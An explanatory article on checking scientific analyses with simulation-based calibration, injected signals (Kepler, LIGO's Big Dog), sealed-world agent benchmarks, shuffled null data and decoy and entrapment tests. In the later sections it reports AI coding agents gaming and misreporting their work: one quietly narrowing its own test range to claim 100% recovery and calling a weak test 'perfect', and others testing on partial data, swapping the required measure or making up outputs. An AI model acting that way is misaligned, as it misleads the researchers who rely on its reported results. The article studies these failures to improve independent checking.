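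When the histogram is not flat, its shape can help identify the fault. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the true value usually falls near the middle of the draws, and the histogram has a hump. If the draws tend to be too low, the true value tends to rank too high, and the histogram rises to the right. The table shows the share of ranks expected in each quarter of the range for the example above. A computer cannot draw from a prior that is flat over all numbers, so these figures assume a very broad one.

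| Code | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Variance passed, true standard deviation 2 | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Variance passed, true standard deviation 0.5 | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% |
| Estimate too low by one (correct) posterior standard deviation | 5% | 11% | 21% | 63% |

The same bug produces a hump or a U depending on the simulated standard deviation. If the tester varied the standard deviation between simulations, the two shapes would partly cancel out, so plotting large and small values separately is worthwhile.

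The idea goes back to 2006, when Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed a similar test in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*. Talts and colleagues applied that test to a linear regression that Stan is known to compute accurately. It wrongly indicated serious problems, while their own rank-based test did not. The rank-based test can still give a false alarm if successive draws resemble each other, as they do in many programs, because the ranks then pile up at both ends. Testers usually deal with this by thinning the draws, for instance by keeping only every tenth.

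Drawing the true values from the prior is essential. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage only on average over the prior, not at any single true value. For example, a model might have one measurement with a standard deviation of 1, and a prior for the mean centred on 0 with the same standard deviation. If a tester fixes the true mean at 3, a correct 95% interval contains it only 41% of the time, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.

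The main drawback is computing time, since every simulation requires a new fit. A few simulations can catch gross errors but provide little evidence about subtle ones. In an example from *Simulation based calibration checking workflow* (Modrák, 2022), the 90% interval for one parameter contained the true value in six of eight simulations, which was consistent with a real coverage anywhere from 40% to 93%.

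### Wrong code that passes

Standard SBC cannot detect code that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so it is interchangeable with the draws and the ranks are uniform. Coverage averaged over the prior also matches the nominal level.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that SBC can detect this failure if the tester also ranks a quantity that depends on the data. Many researchers had thought SBC could never detect it. The paper recommends ranking the likelihood, the probability of the simulated data given a parameter value. The true value tends to make the data much more probable than random draws from the prior do, so its likelihood repeatedly ranks near the top. In their test case, with three data points per simulation, a handful of simulations was enough to reveal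 the problem.

Smaller omissions are harder to find. When the code ignored one of the three data points, it took about 20 simulations to detect the error. When it ignored one of 20, the likelihood of the whole data set showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored point alone still revealed the error fairly quickly, but a tester would have to suspect that point in advance.

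Modrák's worked example includes a realistic version of the bug. The code for a regression declares an intercept and gives it a prior, but leaves it out of the formula that links the parameters to the data. The intercept's own ranks will not show a failure, however many simulations the tester runs. With 20 simulations, the other parameters' ranks look only slightly odd, but the likelihood's ranks clearly fail the check. A plain recovery plot also reveals the bug, because the estimated intercept does not change with the true one.

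Other quantities sometimes reveal an error sooner than the likelihood does. In a case from a Stan users' forum, one variant of a model used a change-of-variables formula with an exponent that was off by one. Modrák and colleagues found that the error showed up first in one of the parameters and the prior density, and much later in the likelihood. The error biased the results slightly, and they think an informal look at the output would probably have missed it.

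Simulated data may not expose a mistake that the simulator and the fit share. If an agent writes both and passes a variance instead of a standard deviation in each, the simulated data have a standard deviation of 4, the fit assumes 4, and the coverage is exactly 68%. Writing the two in different ways makes the same slip less likely to appear in both. Modrák builds the simulator with an explicit loop and the model with matrix algebra. But if both assume, for example, that measurements never contain outliers, simulation won't reveal that real measurements do.

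### Testing near the observed data

A broad prior allows many parameter values that the real data rule out, and most simulations in ordinary SBC use those values. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing values that are plausible given the real data. The tester fits the model to the real data and draws a "true" value from the posterior. The tester then simulates a second data set with this value, fits the model to both data sets together, and ranks the value among the new posterior draws. The ranks should again be uniform, because the posterior from the real data serves as the prior for the second data set.

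One test of posterior SBC used a model of 50 groups with five measurements each. The model can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways, and the software that produces the draws can work poorly with either one, depending on the data. Ordinary SBC found no fault in either version in 500 simulations. Posterior SBC found a fault in one version on data where the groups differed greatly and the measurements were precise. On data with the opposite pattern, it found a fault in the other version, which tended to overestimate how much the groups differ. Stan's built-in warnings also indicated problems in these cases, but not the direction or size of the error.

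Ordinary SBC can also suggest a problem where posterior SBC finds none, as happened with a model of hare and lynx populations fitted to historical data. Posterior SBC was also much faster, running 500 simulations in 2.5 hours, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours to run 250 because its unrealistic parameter values produced data that were slow to fit. An agent with one data set to analyse would therefore do better to start with posterior SBC. But both methods simulate data from the model, so neither tests whether the model suits the real data.

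### Models written by AI

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much that last limitation matters. They assembled 200 faulty statistical programs with 14 types of error, such as a model that makes no allowance for outliers when the data contain them. All the programs ran without reporting a problem. SBC flagged 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the correct ones, so passing it was no evidence that a program was free of these errors. This is a harsh test of SBC, because most of the errors were models that did not suit the data, which SBC is not designed to detect.

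Other checks did better because they use the real data. A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted model and tests whether they resemble the real data, for example in their spread or largest value. It caught 56% of the faulty programs with no false alarms. Combining such checks with convergence diagnostics and a score for predicting unseen data caught 88%, with 2% false alarms, but this combination required a correct program for comparison. Without one, the best combinations caught 62% to 78%. Adding SBC to the predictive checks and convergence diagnostics did not raise their detection rate of 62%.

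Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write programs from plain descriptions. Among the programs that ran, the share that were statistically wrong ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Unit tests detected none of these errors, because they checked only that the program ran and returned numbers of the right shape. When given feedback from the statistical checks, the seven more capable models repaired their faulty programs in 84% of cases. They did so in 71% of cases after a review by another language model, in 46% with no feedback, and in only 36% when told that all unit tests had passed. A weak check can therefore be worse than none, because an agent that sees a pass may stop looking for the error.

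In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) describe a system of the same name that tests more of the computation itself. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write samplers, the programs that produce posterior draws, for 136 models, and ran each sampler on 100 simulated data sets. For most models, the 95% intervals covered the true values close to 95% of the time. For one epidemic model, coverage was only 58%, but an established program also scored 58%, so the AI's code was probably not at fault. Coverage may have been low because the simulation used true values that are unusual under the prior. A tester who looked only at coverage would have rejected a sampler that agreed with the established one.

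All 136 samplers had first passed the system's own checks, and the agent could revise its code after a failure. When Zou and colleagues switched those checks off while the agent wrote the code and applied them afterwards, only 28 of 80 samplers passed. Some of the other 52 may still have given correct answers, since some checks concern speed or documentation. One check looks for a parameter that the code never uses, so that the sampler silently draws it from its prior, the same fault as in Modrák's regression. Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can survive all these checks, and recommend further checking before anyone uses the samplers for confirmatory work.

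Parameter recovery has also found large errors in models that agents built. *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) tests a team of agents on 11 difficult data sets about how drugs act in the body. With Claude Opus 4.8 writing the code, the agents chose the correct model structure every time. Their median parameter error was 7.0%, but the largest was 90.9%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they also chose every structure correctly, but one estimate of a drug's maximum effect was about 1,400 times too large.

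## Can an analysis recover a signal hidden in its data?

Simulated data contain only the kinds of noise that someone thought to simulate. A tester can check an analysis against the noise of a real instrument by adding an artificial signal to real data and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Astronomers and physicists call this injection and recovery. It works like a spike-in, except that the tester usually alters a data file rather than a physical sample.

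Injecting a single signal shows only whether the analysis recovers that one signal. If the tester injects thousands of signals of different strengths, the share recovered at each strength forms a detection-efficiency curve. A working analysis finds nearly all the strong signals and almost none of the very weak ones, and the curve shows the range of strengths over which recovery drops.

### Planets hidden in Kepler's pixels

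NASA's Kepler space telescope watched about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, and this transit repeats once per orbit. Kepler's pipeline adds up the pixels around each star, removes instrumental drifts and searches the resulting brightness record for regular dips. A detection needs at least three transits with a combined strength of at least 7.1 times the noise. The team chose 7.1 so that random noise would cause about one false alarm in the whole mission (Twicken, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016, *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data*).

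Kepler's main purpose was to find out how common Earth-size planets are, so the team had to know how many planets the pipeline missed. Early estimates typically assumed that the processing did not weaken the signals. Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I*, tested this by injecting artificial transits into 89 days of pixel data. The measured strength of single transits averaged about 99.7% of the expected strength, so the assumption was nearly right on average. But they also show a real planet candidate whose transits became shallower because the pipeline wrongly flagged some points within them as cosmic-ray hits and altered those points.

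*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's final test, which covered the full search. The team injected the signal of one artificial planet into the pixel data for each of 146,295 stars, and the pipeline recovered 45,281 of them, or 31%. The expected signal strengths ranged from 0 to 20, from well below the detection threshold to well above it. Many of the signals were deliberately too weak to find, so 31% is not a poor result.

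The table gives points on the curve they fitted for their best-behaved cases: stars with little correlated noise, at least four transits, and orbits shorter than 350 days. The last column shows what an ideal search would find if only random noise made a signal's measured strength differ from its expected strength.

| Expected strength | Recovered by Kepler's pipeline | Recovered by an ideal search |
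|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 14% |
| 7.1 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 42% | 82% |
| 9 | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 85% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 97% | 100% |

The real curve lies to the right of the ideal one, partly because the recovered signals typically measured about 5% weaker than expected. The real curve also levels off at 97%, so the pipeline misses about 3% of signals however strong they are.

Different bugs would change this curve in different ways. If an agent's code halved the strength of every signal, a signal would need a strength of 16 to have the 42% chance of recovery that it should have at 8. If the code skipped one star in ten, the whole curve would drop by a tenth. A tester who injected only signals of strength 30 would notice the second bug but not the first, because a halved signal would still have a strength of 15, which is strong enough to detect reliably.

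Astronomers also use the curve to correct their counts. If the pipeline finds 42 planets with an expected strength of 8, about 100 were probably there. The right correction depends on the stars and planets. The curve levels off at 90% for stars with a lot of correlated noise and at 81% for the faintest stars. For orbits longer than 300 days, such as Earth's, it levels off at 87% to 91%, compared with 95% to 96% for most shorter orbits.

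The curve also depends on the definition of signal strength. *The California-Kepler Survey. III. A Gap in the Radius Distribution* (2017) used a simpler definition and got a curve 15% to 25% lower than an earlier Kepler curve. An agent that took signal strengths from one source and the curve from another would get a wrong planet count without any error message.

Version 9.2 of Kepler's software pipeline contained a silent error of this general kind. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII. The First Fully Uniform Catalog* (Coughlin, Mullally and colleagues, 2015) reports that a new test for rejecting false alarms had a "subtle flaw", which added noise to the test statistic and eliminated many valid signals with long periods. The lost signals may have included some nearly Earth-size candidates at distances from their stars where liquid water could exist. For this version, the team had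 injected simulated planet signals into the data for 198,154 stars, according to NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Planet Detection Metrics* (2015), and the recoveries showed that the search performed unevenly across orbital periods. The next version no longer used the test to reject signals.

Testing the pipeline on known planets is less informative than testing it on injected signals. Twicken and colleagues' final search recovered 99.8% of 3,402 well-established candidates, which looks better than the injection results. But most of these candidates were on the list because earlier versions of the same pipeline had found them, so recovering them could not show whether every version misses some kind of planet.

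Testing whether the search recovers a signal covers only part of the process, because a second stage decides which detections are likely planets. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog* (2017) measures the two stages separately, and notes that an earlier study could not account for planets that the search found but the second stage rejected. Scientists originally made these decisions by eye. Coughlin and colleagues say that a reviewer's decisions could vary with the time of day, their mood and what they had looked at recently, so they replaced the reviewers with fixed rules. An AI agent that makes new choices in every run can be inconsistent too, so a detection-efficiency curve applies only to the saved code that the tester measured.

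Injections into pixels test almost the whole pipeline but take a lot of computing, so the team injected only one signal per star. To see how individual stars differ, the team also injected about 600,000 signals into the data for each of roughly 100 stars, after most of the processing. None of these tests measure how often the pipeline reports planets that do not exist, so the team used inverted and scrambled data to measure that.

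### The Big Dog

Kepler's engineers knew about their injections, but physicists searching for gravitational waves hid an injected signal from almost everyone who would analyse the data. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2010, nobody had yet detected one directly, and physicists were looking for them with the LIGO detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, and the Virgo detector in Italy.

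LIGO's analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly add signals to the data. There might be none, one or several, and the answer would stay in a "Blind Injection Envelope" until the searches were complete. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, explain that these blind injections were hardware injections. The team moved the detector's mirrors the way a passing gravitational wave would appear to, so the false signal went through the instrument as well as the software.

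GWOSC's public data record, *blind_injection*, dates a strong signal to 06:42:19 UTC on 16 September 2010. Its pitch rose as physicists expect when two very dense objects spiral into each other. According to LIGO's account, the scientists on duty recognized it almost at once and alerted partners with optical telescopes and an X-ray satellite, who found no afterglow. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog.

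After months of work, the teams estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They could think of no plausible instrumental cause other than a blind injection. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection, an independent committee reviewed it, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the work was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been a blind injection.

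According to slides by Hayama (2011), one search, which looked for short bursts of any shape, missed the signal because noise was estimated to produce such an event once every 3.27 years, more often than the detection threshold of once in 8 years. The 7,000-year figure came from a search for the expected shape of a merger signal. Both searches were looking at the same injected signal, so a failed recovery may only mean that a method is less sensitive to that kind of signal.

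The analysts had concluded that two black holes merged, but the envelope showed that the injected signal represented a neutron star and a black hole, at a position far from Canis Major. Within hours, the teams traced both differences to the injection software, an old version with an outdated model of the signal and the wrong sign in the data for one detector. Once they allowed for these two bugs, the analysis recovered the right values.

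The "known" answer was therefore wrong, as it was for some of Ran and colleagues' atmospheric-science problems. If the teams had trusted the envelope, they might have changed a correct analysis to match a faulty injection. The analysts could not have caught the sign error, because only the small injection team knew there was an injection to inspect.

The exercise tested how people behave when they think a discovery may be real, which ordinary injections cannot do. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe a scientist's choice that night between working until morning on a possible Nobel Prize and assuming that the signal was fake and getting some sleep. Because the signal might be fake, everyone had a reason to doubt whatever they already believed. But the exercise took six months of work and tested one signal. LIGO ran no blind injections in the first observing run of its upgraded detectors, and Biwer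 and colleagues say it planned none for later runs.

LIGO used open injections to check real detections. After each of its first two confirmed detections, in 2015, the team moved the mirrors to inject ten similar signals. One of the 20 did not count as detected because its strength in one detector fell below the required 5.5. Its expected strength was 6, so noise alone could easily explain the miss. The strengths in these hardware tests agreed with those from software injections, in which the team adds a signal to the recorded data. This agreement supports using software injections to measure an efficiency curve, which requires running large numbers of them. The team also injected signals from 15 imaginary spinning neutron stars, which revealed a constant delay of about 150 microseconds in the injection system.

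### Sealed worlds for AI agents

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the hidden answer of the Big Dog with the repetition of the Kepler tests. AI agents carry out analyses from the CMS experiment, one of the large particle detectors at CERN. Each agent receives a task, a public dataset and a standard simulation of the detector. It has up to 7.5 hours to write a pipeline and may look up published methods on the web. The testers then freeze the pipeline and run it offline on datasets the agent has never seen, which they call "sealed worlds".

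All the datasets, including the public one, come from CMS's detailed detector simulation, so the correct answers are known. The answers differ between sealed worlds. The real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV (particle physicists' unit of mass), but in one world it might be 115 GeV, and some worlds contain no Higgs signal. The simulated detector's faults also vary. For instance, it might measure every particle's momentum slightly too high. An agent that reports the published mass from memory, or tunes its code to the public dataset, will get most of the sealed worlds wrong.

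There are four tasks:

| Task | What the pipeline must determine | Model with the best session |
|---|---|---|
| HiggsLepMass | The Higgs boson's mass and production rate | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HiggsWidth | The Higgs boson's width, which is related to its lifetime, and its production rate | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| LepCalib | Corrections for measurements of electrons and muons | Gemini 4 Argon |
| JetCalib | Corrections for the energies of jets (sprays of particles) | Gemini 4 Argon |

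The first three tasks used 40, 30 and 10 sealed worlds. For JetCalib, the paper's main text gives 10, but the appendix gives 32.

The scoring depends on both the result and its stated uncertainty. For each task, Novák and colleagues wrote an expert reference analysis based on published CMS methods. If an agent's stated uncertainty is *σ*, the reference's is *σ*ref, and *z* is the agent's error divided by *σ*, the basic penalty on one world is

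ln(*σ*/*σ*ref) + ½(*z*² − 1).

When the agent states the same uncertainty as the reference, the first term is zero. The penalty is then 0 for an error of one stated uncertainty, 1.5 for an error of two, and 4 for an error of three. An exact answer has a penalty of −0.5, so the penalties of an accurate analysis average to zero.

The formula makes it unwise to exaggerate or understate the uncertainty. Suppose a mass is off by 1 GeV and the reference uncertainty is also 1 GeV:

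| Stated uncertainty | *z* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GeV | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 1 GeV | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 GeV | 2 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 GeV | 3 | 2.90 |

The testers average the penalties over all the worlds and add a penalty for any bias the worlds share. They also add smaller penalties for faults in the method, such as a statistical model that fits the data poorly. The final score is a percentage of the reference's score, and it halves with each 0.35 added to the total penalty. If the uncertainties are accurate and the method has no other faults, a score of 50% means the agent's analysis is as precise as the reference would be with half the data.

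Novák and colleagues tested eleven models on each task, using three versions of the instructions that ranged from a bare statement of the task to a full expert plan. Each model tried each version three times, for 99 sessions per task. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, at 60% of the reference score, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 31%. No open-weight model averaged more than 10%. On three of the tasks, no session matched the reference. On JetCalib, six sessions beat it, all by Gemini 4 Argon.

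Scores varied greatly between sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% on HiggsLepMass, but three sessions with the same instructions and settings ranged from 8% to 89%. A laboratory that ran the agent once could have received the pipeline that scored 8% or the one that scored 89%. The expert plan did not raise scores, and more computing did not clearly raise them once the model was above its lowest effort setting.

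The agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. Their stated uncertainties were often as small as the reference's, but their results more often missed the true values by more than those uncertainties allowed. Like poor coverage, this shows up only across many datasets with known true values.

The six sessions that beat the reference deserve some caution. Their corrections to the jets' energies were about as close to the truth as the reference's, but their stated uncertainties were about half as large. The reference allows for possible differences between simulation and reality that the sealed worlds do not include. On real data, the experts' wider uncertainties could turn out to be right.

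Novák and colleagues also submitted deliberately flawed pipelines to test the scoring. On HiggsLepMass, a pipeline that always reported a memorized value scored less than 1%, one that skipped the calibration of electrons and muons scored 4%, and one that understated its uncertainties scored 34%. But a pipeline that ignored part of the data scored 76%, well above Claude's average on the task, so a pipeline can score fairly high despite a serious fault.

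Using more sealed worlds also makes it harder for a flawed analysis to beat the expert reference. In a simplified version of the test, some kinds of flawed analysis did so in up to 35% of trials with one world, about 3% or fewer with ten, and under 0.5% with twenty. If the only world had the real Higgs mass, an agent that simply recited 125 GeV would beat the experts.

Novák and colleagues note that the worlds vary mainly in the signal and the detector's response, not in the underlying physics model. The worlds all come from the simulation of one experiment, and the scores depend on the chosen reference analyses and weights. Human experts also have to design each task and decide what should vary. Novák and colleagues therefore say that a high score supports trust only under the tested conditions, and that it complements expert review.

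### When the agent sets its own test

An agent can also run its own injections, which is much easier to arrange. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to inject signals from 100 black-hole mergers into simulated noise for the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector. The agents then had to search for the signals and report what share had a strength above 8.

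In the first run, both agents recovered all 100 signals. The signals had an average strength of about 299, and the weakest was about 124, more than 15 times the threshold. If a bug had removed 90% of every signal's strength, the weakest would still have measured about 12, above the threshold, and both agents would have reported 100% recovery. Claude Code's draft paper nevertheless described the result as "perfect recovery".

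Inguglia then asked for signal strengths between 7 and 50, and neither agent pointed out that this range extended below the detection threshold of 8. Codex used that range, missed one signal that came out at 7.97, and reported 99% recovery. Claude Code quietly raised the lower limit to 8 and reported 100%. Its score was higher because it had removed the signals that the search was most likely to miss.

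The difference between 99% and 100% is almost no evidence of which pipeline is better. Even Codex's test was weak near the threshold. If the strengths were spread evenly from 7 to 50, only two or three of the 100 signals would lie between 7 and 8. Christiansen and colleagues concentrated their injections around the threshold because the efficiency changes there. A tester could prevent both problems by choosing the signals, giving the agent the finished data and keeping the list of answers. Inguglia stresses that this was one simple pipeline run twice, so it does not show how either agent usually behaves.

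Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026), in *gwBenchmarks*, show the benefit of scoring an agent's work independently. They gave fifteen agent configurations eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, such as building a fast substitute for computationally intensive simulations of merging black holes. The agents could test their own work along the way, but a separate program calculated the final scores using a fixed measure and the full validation set.

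Two configurations failed basic checks on their submissions and received no score. Islam and colleagues found that some agents among the other thirteen had tested themselves on only part of the data, replaced the required measure with another, broken the rules of a task or made up outputs. These faults would not have shown in the agents' own scores. The separate scoring also identified honest work that was not good enough, such as the best submission on the hardest modelling task, whose error was about 30 times the target. The models can be compared only approximately because they ran in different software and had no common limit on computing time.

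## Does the analysis report discoveries in data that contain none?

An analysis that reported a signal everywhere would recover every injected signal. To rule this out, a tester needs a negative control. Few fields have one as simple as purified water, so testers usually make null data by rearranging real data to remove any effect. In a drug trial, for instance, they can shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" among the patients.

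An analysis that uses a significance threshold of p < 0.05 should still report an effect in about 5% of shuffles. Passing a single shuffle is weak evidence, because an analysis that finds an effect in 30% of null data sets would pass one shuffle 70% of the time, but ten in a row only 3%.

Shuffling can also replace a formula for the p-value. Burger (2026) notes in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* that complex biological data often lack a ready-made model of what chance would produce, so researchers build one from shuffled samples. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

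Each kind of null data keeps some features of the real data and destroys others:

| Null data | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels shuffled among patients | All the measurements on each patient | The link between group and outcome |
| Each column of a table shuffled separately | The values in each column | Every link between columns |
| Blocks of a time series in a new order | The noise within each block | Signals that repeat at regular intervals |
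| A brightness record turned upside down | The timing and size of the fluctuations | Dips, which become bumps |
| Brain scans of people at rest, analysed as if they had done a task | The noise of real scans | Nothing, because there was no task |

### Careless shuffles

Shuffling the labels won't reveal an analysis's false positives if it removes the feature of the noise that causes them. Suppose an agent compares 100 cells from each of five treated mice with 100 cells from each of five untreated ones. The treatment does nothing, but 10% of the variation between cells comes from differences between mice. If the agent treats the 1,000 cells as independent, it will find a significant effect about 55% of the time. If a tester shuffles the labels among cells, each mouse's cells are split between both groups, and the false-positive rate falls to 5%, which hides the error. Shuffling the labels among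 whole mice would expose it.

The shuffle also has to come before any step that uses the labels. Suppose an agent picks the 100 genes that differ most between patients and controls, then trains a program to tell the two groups apart with those genes. With thousands of genes to pick from, the program can look accurate even if the data are noise. If the tester shuffles the labels after the agent has picked the genes, accuracy drops to chance and the original result looks genuine. If the tester instead shuffles first and reruns everything, the program looks accurate even with shuffled labels, which exposes the error. In a since-retracted study of microbes in tumours, labels leaked into the data in a similar way.

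### Upside-down stars

In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) turned brightness records upside down or scrambled their order to measure how many of Kepler's planet candidates were noise. The two methods complement each other. For example, a high-energy particle can make a pixel suddenly lose sensitivity, and the resulting drop in brightness may look like part of a transit. Scrambling preserves that drop, while inversion turns it into a rise.

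The team ran the signals found in these data through the same automatic rules as the real ones and counted how many passed as planets. They used that count to estimate the catalog's reliability, the share of candidates not caused by noise. Even strict rules can give low reliability if planets are rare. If a search picks up 5,000 noise signals and 100 planets, and the rules reject 98% of the noise and keep every planet, the catalog has 200 candidates and half are noise.

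Reliability was above 98% for orbits shorter than 100 days. For weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars, it was only 50.5%. This low reliability affects estimates of how common Earth-like planets are. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the estimated number of small planets with Earth-like orbits changed by a factor of about 10, depending on whether a few candidates were reliable.

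### Decoys in protein identification

Protein researchers include null data in the real analysis. They cut proteins into short pieces called peptides, and a mass spectrometer breaks the peptides up and records the masses of the fragments. A search program then finds the peptide in a database that best fits each record. Some of these matches are wrong, and the researchers do not know which ones.

In a target-decoy search, the database also contains decoys, false sequences that the researchers make by shuffling or reversing the real ones (the targets). With equal numbers of each, a wrong match should land on a decoy about as often as on a target. The number of matching decoys therefore estimates the number of wrong targets. If *T* targets and *D* decoys score above a cutoff, the estimated false discovery rate, the expected share of reported targets that are wrong, is (*D* + 1)/*T*. Here is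 the count for an invented search:

| Score cutoff | Targets | Decoys | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,500 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 35 | 2,000 | 19 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 2,300 | 68 | 3.0% |

A researcher who accepts a rate of 1% would choose a cutoff of 35 and report 2,000 peptides, of which about 20 are probably wrong.

This method estimates a rate but cannot directly evaluate the wrong matches among the targets, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps*. The estimate is too low if decoys are easier to reject than other wrong matches. Many programs rerank their matches using machine learning trained on the labels that mark the decoys. If a program learns to recognize decoys, *D* falls even though the targets are no more accurate.

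### Entrapment

Entrapment tests the estimate from outside. The tester adds more false sequences to the database, either shuffled ones or ones from an unrelated species, and the program treats them as real targets. Any match to one of them is an error. If the program reports *N*<sub>T</sub> original and *N*<sub>E</sub> entrapment peptides, and the entrapment set is *r* times as large as the original one, the estimated share of false discoveries is

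*N*<sub>E</sub>(1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*<sub>T</sub> + *N*<sub>E</sub>).

The tester cannot see errors among the original peptides, so the term *N*<sub>E</sub>/*r* allows for them. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) prove in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* that, under reasonable assumptions, this formula overestimates the true share on average and so gives an upper bound. Leaving out 1/*r* gives a lower bound.

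Suppose a program reports 2,000 peptides at a stated rate of 1%, with *r* = 1. If 8 of them are entrapment peptides, the bounds are 0.4% and 0.8%, which supports the stated rate. If 30 are, the bounds are 1.5% and 3%, so the program has exceeded its stated rate. If 12 are, the bounds are 0.6% and 1.2%, and the test is inconclusive.

Wen and colleagues found that only 3 of 17 published studies had used entrapment in a way that could show a program was sound. A common mistake was to treat a low lower bound as proof of success. Wen and colleagues also introduced a tighter upper bound, calculated by pairing each original peptide with a shuffled copy and comparing their scores.

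They then tested several programs at a stated rate of 1%. Four programs for an older and better-understood way of running the spectrometer came close to their stated rates. Three programs for a newer method, data-independent acquisition, did worse. The table gives the number of data sets in each category:

| Program | Peptides: within 1% | Peptides: unclear | Peptides: above 1% | Proteins: within 1% | Proteins: unclear | Proteins: above 1% |
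|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectronaut | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

(For DIA-NN and Spectronaut, the "peptide" results count each peptide separately for each electric charge it carries.)

The worst peptide results came from single cells, which contain very little protein. The true error rate for these data was probably between 2.3% and 4.7% for DIA-NN and between 3.8% and 7.6% for Spectronaut. DIA-NN reported about 48% more peptides from the single-cell data than it would have at an estimated error rate of 1%. A program that understates its error rate can therefore look better than other programs because it reports more discoveries. An AI agent that runs such a program and repeats its stated 1% will report the wrong error rate, even if the agent's own code is correct.

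Other researchers have objected that testing programs with shuffled sequences is circular when the programs themselves rely on shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit, but their lower bound requires only that the entrapment sequences are absent from the sample. In the clearest failures, that bound alone was above 1%. They also checked their method on a mixture of 18 known proteins, using castor-bean sequences as a second kind of entrapment, and its estimates agreed closely with the count of castor-bean errors. Neither kind of entrapment fully represents errors in which a program mistakes one peptide for a very similar one. ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment* now offers an early version of the test as a shared benchmark.

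### Brain scans with no task

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often look for clusters, which are groups of neighbouring voxels that all pass a first threshold, and test whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce. The standard formulas for this test assume a particular pattern of noise across the brain. Developers had mostly checked the formulas on simulated data, which may not contain the complicated noise in real brain scans.

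Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, used real brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They made up task timings, such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest, and analysed the scans as if the people had done these tasks. Each analysis used a random selection of people and looked either for brain activity in one group or for a difference between two groups. They ran 3 million analyses with three popular software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and at most 5% of the analyses should have found anything.

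Tests of single voxels kept false positives within the 5% limit, but cluster tests often did not. With a lenient first threshold of p = 0.01, the highest false-positive rate was 70%. With a threshold of 0.001, the rates were much lower but usually still above 5%. An informal rule did worse by accepting any cluster of at least 10 voxels that passed the 0.001 threshold. The 2015 preprint *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* reports that the rule produced a false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools.

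Eklund and colleagues traced the problem mainly to noise that stays correlated over longer distances than the formulas assume, so large clusters arise by chance more often. A permutation test, which needs no such assumption, had a false positive rate of about 5% when it compared two groups. It sometimes failed for single groups, where it assumes symmetrical errors.

The paper originally said that the results called into question "some 40,000 fMRI studies", and news outlets repeated the number. The team soon corrected this. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols explains that 40,000 was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. He multiplied it by the shares of papers that had original data (80%), corrected for multiple tests (59%), used clusters (79%) and used the lenient threshold (24%), which left about 3,500 papers. Those papers are not necessarily wrong, because a strong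 effect would survive a better test. He also estimated that 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests.

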